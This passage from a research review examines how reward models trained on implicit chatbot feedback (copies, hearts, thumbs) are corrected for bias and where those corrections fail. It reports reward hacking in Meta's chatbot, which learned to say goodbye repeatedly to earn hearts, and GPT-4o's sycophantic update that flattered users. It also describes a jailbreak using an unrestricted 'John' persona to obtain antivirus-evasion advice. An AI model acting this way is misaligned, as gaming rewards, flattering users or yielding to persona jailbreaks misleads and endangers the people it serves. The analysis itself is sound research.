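Two other comparisons are missing. SAR-EM uses the same preference weights as ImplicitRM, so testing both would show whether ImplicitRM's extra hidden variable helps. A reward model trained on all the true labels would show how much room for improvement remains. ImplicitRM's R² of 0.31 on HelpSteer would be close to the best possible result if that model reached 0.33, but if it reached 0.6, ImplicitRM would have recovered only about 40% of what the naive objective loses.

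### A hiding rule that ignores the text

ImplicitRM is meant to correct for selection bias, but the simulation doesn't appear to contain any. According to the paper's appendix, Wang and colleagues hide or restore copies of liked responses at random until a share α of the liked responses have a copy.

Under this rule, a liked table of facts and a liked joke are equally likely to be copied. This is the SCAR assumption. The paper says real feedback violates it, and attributes the weaker results of other PU methods to it. The main body of the paper also describes a propensity that depends on the true preference, and mentions no other effect of the text. The paper links to its code, and anyone relying on these results should check whether the code follows the same rule.

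If it does, the experiment with the frozen propensity network needs a different interpretation. Wang and colleagues conclude from the drop in R² that propensities differ between responses, but in this simulation they all equal α. An untrained network typically outputs values near 0.5, so R² may have dropped because freezing the network fixed the propensity at the wrong level.

Uniform hiding also makes the naive objective look worse than it is. With enough data, a naive reward model learns αp(x), and R² penalizes the low scores but gives no credit for the correct order. Compared with a model that learns p(x), the naive model's mean squared error is higher by

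(1 − α)² × average of p(x)².

On UltraFeedback, the reported errors imply that either 30% or 70% of the labels are positive. Suppose 30% are positive and a model with correctly scaled scores would have an R² of 0.52. At α = 0.1, the naive model's low scores alone would then reduce its R² by about 0.77, or by 2.3 if 70% of the labels were positive. This scale error could therefore account for all of the reported gap of 0.65, and a developer could remove it by dividing every score by α. At α = 0.9, the scale error accounts for a gap of at most 0.03, so something else must explain most of the reported 0.1.

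ImplicitRM could also have improved its R² without separating liking from copying, if its estimate of liking converged to the square root of the copying rate. Suppose half of the liked responses in PKU-SafeRLHF keep their copies, and the text fully determines whether a response is liked. The naive solution would then have an R² of 0.46 to 0.54, and the square-root solution 0.81 to 0.84. The reported figures are 0.55 for the naive method and 0.79 for ImplicitRM. The assumptions are too simple for this match to prove that ImplicitRM reached the square-root solution, but the calculation shows that a high R² is possible without a correct estimate of the propensity.

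A better test would make the propensity depend on the text. HelpSteer would suit this because it also has ratings for verbosity. Researchers could keep 80% of the copies of concise liked responses and 10% of the copies of wordy liked responses, then check whether each method still ranks a helpful wordy response above a less helpful concise one. They should also report a ranking metric, since errors in scale can't affect it.

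### SAR-EM with uneven propensities

Bekker and colleagues varied the propensity in their tests of SAR-EM. They used eight standard classification datasets, the smallest with 683 breast cancer cases and the largest with more than half a million patches of forest. Others covered newsgroup posts, mushrooms and hospital patients.

They gave every example four artificial yes-or-no attributes. They sorted each dataset into five clusters of similar examples and chose a separate random distribution of the attributes for each cluster. The attributes determined an example's propensity, which is the chance that a positive example kept its label. With all four in use, an example with none of them had a propensity of 0.2, and each attribute multiplied this by about 1.4, up to 0.8 for an example with all four. They split each dataset five times into training and test data and drew five sets of labels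 for each split, which made 25 runs.

All the methods used logistic regression. Bekker and colleagues compared SAR-EM with the naive approach and two methods that assume SCAR, and also trained a model on all the true labels as an upper limit. They measured ranking by the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. SAR-EM ranked significantly better than the naive approach and both SCAR methods across the eight datasets.

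The naive approach sometimes beat the SCAR methods, so a correction based on a false assumption can be worse than no correction. Bekker and colleagues explain that a SCAR method tries to classify the right share of examples as positive. If it picks the wrong ones, it makes both false positives and false negatives, while the naive approach makes mostly false negatives.

These results are better evidence than ImplicitRM's that a likelihood method can correct for selection bias, because the simulation includes selection bias and the researchers ran it more than once. But Bekker and colleagues specified for SAR-EM which attributes affected the propensity, and a chatbot developer usually doesn't have that information.

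The evidence that SAR-EM recovered the propensities is less clear. Bekker and colleagues call the estimates very accurate because their mean squared error was below 0.1 on every dataset except the mushroom dataset. But the true propensities all lay between 0.2 and 0.8, so guessing 0.5 for every example would give an error of at most 0.09. They also often found errors close to zero, which are more convincing.

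### CleanRM with flipped labels

Pan and colleagues tested CleanRM on the same three datasets as ImplicitRM, but flipped labels in both directions, so some disliked responses appeared as liked. They trained a reward model on the clean labels and used its predictions to set the chance that each label would flip. Unlike ImplicitRM's hiding rule, this one depends on the text. They left 5% of the training labels clean for CleanRM to use, and corrupted the validation data in the same way as the rest. Choosing settings on corrupted data is realistic, since a developer wouldn't have a large set of true preferences for tuning.

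| R² | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive objective | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| SelectiveRM, no clean labels | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| TrainRef, best competing method | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM with one noise rate for all responses | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| CleanRM with forward correction | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

The negative figure means that the naive model did worse than giving every response the average score. Letting the noise rates vary with the text made a large difference, especially on HelpSteer. The corrected loss also did better than forward correction on all three datasets, although its negative weights could have made training less stable. Some competing methods had a lower mean absolute error on each dataset, as with ImplicitRM.

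CleanRM's 0.34 on HelpSteer is not comparable with ImplicitRM's 0.31. The reported errors imply that about 10% of the labels in CleanRM's version of the dataset belong to the smaller class, compared with about 32% in ImplicitRM's. The two papers must have used different cutoffs between liked and disliked, or different parts of the data.

The comparison doesn't include a reward model trained only on the clean labels. For HelpSteer, 5% of the data is up to about 1,800 labels, which might be enough to train a small network on top of a good backbone. If that model worked as well as CleanRM, the noisy feedback would add nothing.

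Pan and colleagues varied the number of clean labels. On UltraFeedback, with 20% of the other labels flipped in each direction, R² stayed above 0.47 even when CleanRM had a fifth of its usual clean labels, about 1% of the training data. They conclude that a few clean labels are enough, but the clean labels may instead contribute little on this dataset, since SelectiveRM reached 0.46 without any.

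The noise in that experiment was also mild for implicit feedback, with rates from 5% to 20%. The results therefore don't show whether CleanRM would cope with feedback like that on the conversational replies in the running example, where a single copy can count as 19 likes.

### The shared backbone

Both ImplicitRM and CleanRM use FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, an existing reward model already trained to predict preferences, as their default backbone. HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF are popular training data for such models, so anyone interpreting these results should check whether the backbone's model card lists them.

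An overlap would mean that the true labels had already shaped the vectors from which both methods learn. Hiding a label from the small network on top would not remove that information, which might even have come from responses in the test set. The overlap would help every method, including the naive one, but perhaps not equally. For example, methods that look for labels inconsistent with those of similar texts would benefit from a backbone that already separates good responses from bad.

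ImplicitRM's results with Qwen3 and LLaMA2 provide some reassurance, because these are general language models, not reward models. With Qwen3-8B, ImplicitRM reached an R² of 0.75 on PKU-SafeRLHF, only slightly below the 0.79 with the default backbone. Pan and colleagues found similar results for CleanRM, with 0.76 for Qwen3-8B and 0.80 for the default. Neither paper reports such a check for HelpSteer or UltraFeedback, where scores were already much lower.

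### Safety after reinforcement learning

To test the effect of reward models on chatbots, Wang and colleagues trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF with simulated feedback and used them to fine-tune two small language models. They then gave the fine-tuned models harmful requests from three benchmarks and had another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judge whether each response was safe. Each score is the share of responses it judged safe.

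| Language model | Benchmark | Naive objective | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | StrongReject | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WildGuardMix | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-4B | HarmBench | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-4B | StrongReject | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-4B | WildGuardMix | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

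These results are the best evidence that ImplicitRM did more than correct the scale of the scores. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each response with others to the same prompt and usually divides by the spread of their rewards, so multiplying every reward by the same constant makes almost no difference. If the naive model had only scored everything too low, the chatbot trained with it should have been as safe as the one trained with ImplicitRM.

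But the fine-tuning lasted only 20 steps, and the paper reports one result for each combination. The evaluation used 2,000 test cases from HarmBench, so the choice of cases adds only about one percentage point of uncertainty to the difference between two scores. Variation between training runs could add more. The paper also doesn't report the language models' scores before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether the naive reward model made them safer or less safe.

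The judge's instructions count any refusal as safe, so a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score. In one published example, the prompt is a request for help evading antivirus software, with a second answer from "John", a character with no restrictions. The chatbots trained with the naive objective and with SelectMix refused in their own voice but gave technical advice as John. The one trained with ImplicitRM refused in both answers, writing twice that it "cannot, will not, and must not" help. Refusing is right here, but the experiment doesn't test whether the same chatbot still answers harmless questions.

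Pan and colleagues used nearly the same procedure for CleanRM, again with 20 steps and a judge that counts refusals as safe. Compared with the naive objective, CleanRM raised Qwen3-8B's HarmBench score from 0.67 to 0.79 and its score on a benchmark of toxic requests from 0.29 to 0.52. For LLaMA3.1-8B, the scores rose from 0.52 to 0.70 and from 0.40 to 0.58. The best competing method scored lower than CleanRM in all four cases.

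Wang and colleagues report gains for CausalRM that are about three times as large as ImplicitRM's gains over the naive objective with Qwen2.5-7B, which were 15.3% on WildGuardMix and 10.5% on HarmBench. This doesn't show that CausalRM is the better method, because a percentage gain depends on the starting score. If CausalRM's 49.2% on WildGuardMix is a relative gain in a score that can't exceed 1, its baseline scored at most 0.67. The naive objective scored 0.77 in ImplicitRM's experiment, so even a perfect score would have been a gain of only 31%.

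## What real logs and deployed chatbots show

Real logs record how users give feedback, which the researcher has to decide in a simulation. A fair test on a real log also needs separate evidence of what users liked. A few public datasets from recommender systems and search engines contain such evidence, but the published experiments on live chatbots mostly measure more feedback of the kind found in the logs.

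### Ratings of randomly chosen items

Ratings held back from an ordinary log have the same bias as the rest of the log, so they don't give a fair test. Suppose 100 of 1,000 listeners seek out a song and rate it. Of those, 90 like it, but only 200 of the other 900 would. The log shows 90% approval when the true figure is 29%, and a model that predicts 90% will do well on the held-back ratings. If the service instead picks songs at random and asks people to rate them, the ratings will average out to the true figure.

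Two small datasets contain both ordinary ratings and ratings of randomly chosen items. Researchers train on the first kind and test on the second. Yahoo! R3, from a song recommendation service, has 311,704 ordinary ratings and 54,000 ratings of random songs. Coat, which covers clothing, has ratings from 290 people, who each rated an average of 24 items in the ordinary way and 16 chosen at random.

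The selection bias in these datasets is real, but researchers construct the clicks from ratings. They count a rating of four or five as a click and everything else as no click, so the data contain no accidental clicks. A missing click also often means that the listener never came across the song, whereas missing feedback in a chatbot's log rarely means that the user never saw the response.

In *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues tested their propensity-weighted loss on Yahoo! R3. With this loss, the top five recommendations scored 20.4% higher on a standard measure of ranking quality than those of ExpoMF, the older EM method. Among the 500 least popular songs, it beat the best competing method by 11.8%, although ExpoMF was better at choosing a single top song. They suspect this is because their propensities depended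 only on a song's popularity and ignored differences between users.

The gain looks smaller in a later comparison. Lin and colleagues compared the same loss with their own four-group method and with plain matrix factorization, a standard recommender that doesn't correct for exposure. They also added a third dataset with random exposure, KuaiRand. The figures measure how well the top five recommendations are ranked, where 1 is perfect.

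| Method | Yahoo! R3 | Coat | KuaiRand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain matrix factorization | 0.669 | 0.553 | 0.378 |
| ExpoMF | 0.623 | 0.525 | 0.359 |
| Propensity-weighted loss | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.380 |
| Lin and colleagues, user-and-item version | 0.687 | 0.595 | 0.398 |

The propensity-weighted loss again beat ExpoMF, but plain matrix factorization beat it by about as much. Weighting by propensities guessed from popularity therefore gave almost no improvement here. The four-group method improved on plain matrix factorization by 3% to 8%. This is the best evidence that a likelihood objective of ImplicitRM's type can recover preferences from data with real selection bias.

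But Lin and colleagues used 20% of the random ratings to choose the settings for each method, which a developer with only clicks couldn't do. All the methods in the table had this advantage, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show how well any of them would do without those ratings. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues chose their settings using only clicks, reweighted by the same popularity-based propensities.

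Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Implicit Feedback via Weakly Supervised Learning*, propose PURL, a method that doesn't treat unclicked items as dislikes. It requires the overall share of items users like, which it estimates by using optimal transport to match clicked items with unclicked ones. They report better recommendations on three real-world datasets. As with the SCAR estimators, though, a correct overall share can't fix selection bias on its own.

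### Baidu's clicks against expert grades

Search engines allow a much larger test, because experts can grade the results. Baidu, the Chinese search engine, released more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022, with expert grades from 0 to 4 for 397,572 pairs of queries and documents. The team that released the data tried four corrections for position bias, and the models trained with them did no better overall than a model trained on raw clicks.

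Hager, Deffayet and colleagues suspected problems with that experiment because a random ranking scored higher than every model in it. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (2024), they removed placeholder documents, which made up about a fifth of the data, trained a new language model to represent the text, and tuned each method separately. The new comparison used about 1.8 million sessions for training and 6,985 graded queries for testing.

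Clicks from Baidu's users clearly had a position bias to correct. Three methods that compare the same document in different positions found that attention fell steeply down the page, and Regression-EM, which compares documents with similar text, found the same.

The next table gives the ranking scores, which add up the expert grades of the top ten results, with less weight on lower positions. A pointwise loss treats each document separately, as when a reward model is trained on single responses, while a listwise loss compares all the results on a page. The LambdaRank loss gives more weight to mistakes that lower the ranking score more.

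| Loss | Correction for position | Language-model features | Traditional features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | None | 7.55 | 6.76 |
| Pointwise | Two-tower model | 7.64 | 6.70 |
| Pointwise | Regression-EM | 7.66 | 6.73 |
| Pointwise | Inverse propensity weighting | 7.44 | 6.72 |
| Listwise | None | 7.84 | 7.44 |
| Listwise | DLA | 7.89 | 7.51 |
| LambdaRank | None | 8.23 | 7.81 |
| LambdaRank | Pairwise debiasing | 8.22 | 7.76 |

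No correction changed the score by more than about 0.11. Switching from a pointwise loss to LambdaRank without any correction added 0.69 with the language-model features and 1.05 with the traditional ones.

Regression-EM matters most here because it is the method most similar to ImplicitRM, though it has the easier task of estimating a propensity that depends only on position. It was the only pointwise correction that produced a significant improvement, but the improvement was small and depended on the features.

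All the pointwise corrections improved click prediction. With the language-model features, the average loss on new clicks fell from 0.221 to between 0.213 and 0.215. The rankings hardly changed, but a developer who judged the corrections by the likelihood of the logged clicks would have concluded that they worked.

BM25, a much older method, did better than all of these models, with a score of 9.54. It scores a document by how often it contains the words of the query, and it needs no clicks. BM25 was also one of the traditional features, so the models that used those features already had a better ranking in their inputs than the one they learned from clicks.

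Corrections had larger effects when Hager and colleagues used them to train whole language models, but they did not reliably improve the models. The two-tower correction raised the pointwise score from 7.25 to 7.46, while inverse propensity weighting lowered it to 6.30. The best language model scored 8.48 and used a listwise loss with no correction.

#### How much the result counts against the corrections

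The experts' grades may not measure what users want. Experts judge a document against the text of a query, which may not state the user's purpose. If experts and users disagree, a correction could recover users' preferences perfectly and still score badly. Yahoo! R3 and Coat avoid this problem because ordinary users provided the test ratings.

The graded documents also differ from the clicked ones, because users saw only the top ten results, while the experts graded documents drawn from the top 1,000 candidates, many of which were presumably irrelevant. A model trained on clicks among ten plausible results can't learn much about rejecting irrelevant documents, which BM25, a word-matching formula, does easily. Only 12.7% of the graded queries appeared in the training data. These differences could explain why BM25 performed best, but they add no evidence that the corrections work.

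Hager and colleagues think the position bias could probably be identified from the click data, since four estimates of it agreed. The team that released the data suggested that users' behavior was more complex than the model, which corrects only for position. Hager and colleagues object that in earlier studies, correcting for position still helped when behavior was more complex, though less than using the right model did. They also stress that the result comes from one dataset.

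Other work on the same data hasn't overturned the finding. Hager and colleagues recount that the organizers of a 2023 research competition found that DLA beat an uncorrected pointwise loss but only marginally beat an uncorrected listwise one. The winners of an earlier competition used a two-tower model, but competitors didn't report scores without the correction.

Later papers have tried richer models of clicking. *Contextual Dual Learning Algorithm with Listwise Distillation for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (2024) accounts for the surrounding results. *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) trains on 485,342 Baidu sessions and compares against both an uncorrected model and BM25, as any such test should. It leaves out sessions with no clicks on the top ten results. That is reasonable for ranking, but Hager and colleagues kept such sessions because a model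 needs them to predict the probability of a click. A reward model for single responses needs them too, and they make up nearly all of a chatbot's log.

### What users write back

Chatbot users, unlike search users, also leave feedback in their next message, where they may write "great job", point out a mistake or rephrase their question. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied such messages in two public collections. LMSYS comes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena, and WildChat comes from a free service whose users agreed to share their conversations.

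Researchers labeled every message after the first in about 110 conversations. Users gave feedback far more often than they do with buttons. The user's second message contained feedback in 43 of 74 LMSYS conversations and 30 of 34 WildChat ones. Most feedback was negative, and praise was rare. A developer who uses messages therefore has explicit dislikes, which a log of which responses users copied never contains.

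However, these labels are hard to collect at scale. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback in whole conversations. Only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it missed 64% of the messages that did contain it. A reward model trained on its labels would inherit both kinds of error, in addition to any difference between what users feel and what they write.

Praise can also be misleading even when it is labeled correctly. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than requests in general. Liu and colleagues read some of these conversations and found users praising the chatbot for not refusing improper requests. In LMSYS, some users trying to get around a chatbot's safety rules used praise to encourage it to continue. Such praise is partly a tactic, so it's a poor measure of how much the user liked the last answer.

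#### Training on the messages

Liu and colleagues then used the feedback to train two small language models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. The simplest method used only whether the feedback was positive or negative, training the model to produce more responses like the praised ones and fewer like the criticized ones. Other versions had GPT-4o-mini write new answers for the model to imitate. The table shows the MT-Bench and WildBench results for training on WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench has longer, harder requests from real users.

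| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Praised and criticized responses | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers where users had criticized the old one | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that also took the criticism into account | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

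Praise and criticism helped Mistral, which started with low scores, but barely changed Vicuna's MT-Bench score and lowered its WildBench score. With LMSYS data, Vicuna's WildBench score fell further, to 21.3.

The comparison with random requests matters because it shows how much a model gains from imitating GPT-4o-mini without any user feedback. On WildBench, training on random requests scored higher than both versions that used criticism. Using the content of the criticism produced the best MT-Bench scores in the table but sharply lowered WildBench scores. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow them less closely.

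This experiment shows that raw feedback is a noisy training signal. It doesn't show whether a correction would help, because none of the versions estimated which users stay silent or how often the labels are wrong. GPT-4 graded the answers, and *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) argues that users' reactions contain information that language models miss. If so, the grades would understate the value of that feedback.

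### Hearts in Meta's chatbot

Han and colleagues provide the most detailed public account of naive training in a live product. Users of Meta's chatbot can press on a reply and add a heart, which they do for about 0.1% of messages. A heart is a voluntary rating, so it's less implicit than copying a reply, but a missing heart is just as ambiguous as a missing copy.

Their training set had a million replies. They raised the share with hearts to 10%, which makes the predicted probabilities far too high but doesn't affect which reply scores higher. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model. All three got rewards for helpfulness and safety, and two also got a reward for predicted hearts. In a live test, they assigned users to the versions at random and collected at least a million prompts for each.

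| | No reward for hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The larger increase is well established, with a 95% confidence interval of 19% to 37%. The smaller increase is less certain. Its interval is 0.7% to 19%, and the calculation treats prompts as independent, although one person may have written many of them. If correlation between the same person's prompts raised the variance by just 17%, the smaller increase would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

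The goodbyes are a case of reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

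Still, goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. Even if adding a goodbye doubled a reply's chance of a heart, the rise in goodbyes from 0.72% to 2.8% of replies would increase hearts by only about 2%. Han and colleagues found that the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, while reply length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, where users had also given most hearts before.

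#### What a live test can measure

Like a copying rate, the rate of heart reactions depends on both liking and propensity, so a 28% increase could come from either. People may like cheerful replies more, or a heart may just seem like the natural response to them.

The running example shows how far copying can diverge from what users like. Suppose a chatbot gives factual answers to half the prompts in some group and conversational replies to the other half. Users like 75% of its responses and copy 28.5%. After training on naive scores, it gives factual answers 99% of the time, and users copy 47.6% of its responses but like only 60%. A live test would show two-thirds more copies even though users liked fewer of the responses.

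Another result from Han and colleagues has the same limit. They used the reward model to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in live tests. The reward model therefore forecasts hearts well, which is what the naive objective trains it to do, but the correlation isn't evidence that it can forecast liking.

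Han and colleagues offer one piece of evidence from outside the heart data. New users whose rate of giving hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. The same difference in thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds. They controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but people who were keen from the start may both leave more hearts and come back more often. The live test didn't measure whether the extra hearts led more people to return.

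### Thumbs and the sycophantic GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a more serious failure. In late April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were geared toward pleasing users at the expense of honesty or the users' interests. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version four days after the rollout started.

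The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down. OpenAI's early assessment is that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also notes that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. However, the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that isolated the effect of the thumbs reward. The episode is therefore good evidence that such a reward can contribute to sycophancy, but it doesn't show how much this one did.

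Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and users who tried the model in a live test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. Its live tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. If users approve more of agreeable answers, a test that measures approval will favor the model that gives them.

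OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behavior problems even when live tests look good.

### Misjudging what users like, and liking the wrong thing

A reward model trained on user feedback can fail because it predicts users' preferences incorrectly, or because users like something a chatbot shouldn't do. Correcting for missing or noisy feedback addresses only the first problem.

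Meta's chatbot may have learned to say goodbye early because users who like a reply are more likely to leave a heart if it ends with a goodbye. Suppose users like 60% of replies with or without a goodbye, but leave a heart on 0.4% of the ones they like with a goodbye and 0.2% of the ones they like without. The naive objective would score replies with goodbyes twice as high. Dividing by the correct propensities would score both kinds of reply at 0.6, so training would not favor early goodbyes.

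Correcting for selection bias may not reduce sycophancy if users really do prefer it, as OpenAI's live test suggests, and could even make it worse. For example, users might like 80% of flattering reviews of their writing and 60% of candid ones, but give a thumbs-up to 5% of the candid reviews they like and only 3% of the flattering ones they like. The naive scores, which are the thumbs-up rates across all reviews, would then be 0.030 for candid reviews and 0.024 for flattering ones. A perfect correction would replace them with 0.6 and 0.8, and training would push the chatbot towards flattery.

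Sincere praise for improper answers in Liu and colleagues' data presents the same difficulty. Han and colleagues also noticed that their reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since users rarely leave a heart on those. Filtering out unsafe examples made only a marginal difference, so they relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. That reward addresses a bad target more directly than a better estimate of p(x) could, but safety still declined in both versions trained on hearts.

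These chatbot studies don't show whether a correction would recover what users liked. Han and colleagues used the naive objective, Liu and colleagues used the feedback uncorrected, and OpenAI doesn't describe any correction. Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM only on feedback simulated from rated datasets. None of them tested a likelihood objective on a real chatbot's log. The closest evidence is Lin and colleagues' gains on ratings and the small, uneven gains from Regression-EM on Baidu's clicks. In both cases, the researchers restricted the propensity in ways that ImplicitRM doesn't.

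A chatbot company could run the missing test by using the design of Yahoo! R3. It would train a reward model only on whether users copied replies, then pick replies at random and ask the users who received them if they liked the reply. With 500 answers for each kind of reply, the standard error would be at most 2.2 percentage points, easily small enough to tell an approval rate of 60% from one of 90%. The company would have to keep the answers out of training and tuning, and check whether users who declined to answer differed from those who answered.

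### When the trained model changes the log

All the objectives described so far treat the log as fixed. But once a company deploys a model trained on one log, that model's replies fill the next log, which changes what the company can learn.

Some kinds of reply may almost disappear. In the example where the chatbot ended up giving factual answers 99% of the time, 1,000 prompts would produce only ten conversational replies. If users copy 9% of such replies, there is a 39% chance that they copy none of the ten. Even a developer who had since learned the correct propensities would then estimate that nobody likes conversational replies, and because the chatbot would seldom write them, there would be little new data to correct the estimate.

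The propensities can change too. Suppose a new version adds a friendly closing line to conversational replies. The line doesn't affect how many users like the replies, but it raises the propensity to copy them from 0.1 to 0.2. Users now copy 18% of these replies, and a developer who still divides by 0.1 would estimate that 180% of users like them. Smaller changes are more dangerous because they produce wrong estimates that look plausible.

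Search engines have had this problem for longer. In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager and colleagues discuss earlier findings that two-tower models rank results less well when they learn from clicks on a better search engine. They attribute the decline mainly to models that don't match how users behave and to flaws in how researchers had simulated good search engines, so improving a product need not make its logs worse for retraining. But a developer can't easily confirm that a model matches users' behavior. In the Baidu study, the models that ranked results best also tended to agree with Baidu's original order, which makes it hard to tell how much they had learned from the clicks.

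Meta's published test covers a single round of training. If the company had deployed the version with the highest weight, a second round would have started from a log with about four times as many goodbyes. Users might have kept rewarding goodbyes, which would have strengthened the model's tendency to say them, or they might have tired of them and stopped. The first log doesn't show which would have happened, because it records how people reacted when goodbyes were rare.

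A developer can limit the damage by keeping some of the log independent of the reward model, for example by choosing the style of reply at random for 5% of prompts. In the example above, this would add about 25 conversational replies per 1,000 prompts, however strongly the trained chatbot favored factual ones. The developer could also leave a small group of users on the old model for several months, to see whether the new model keeps getting more hearts or copies. But the developer can't learn the propensities from random replies, so it would also need to survey users again after each major update.
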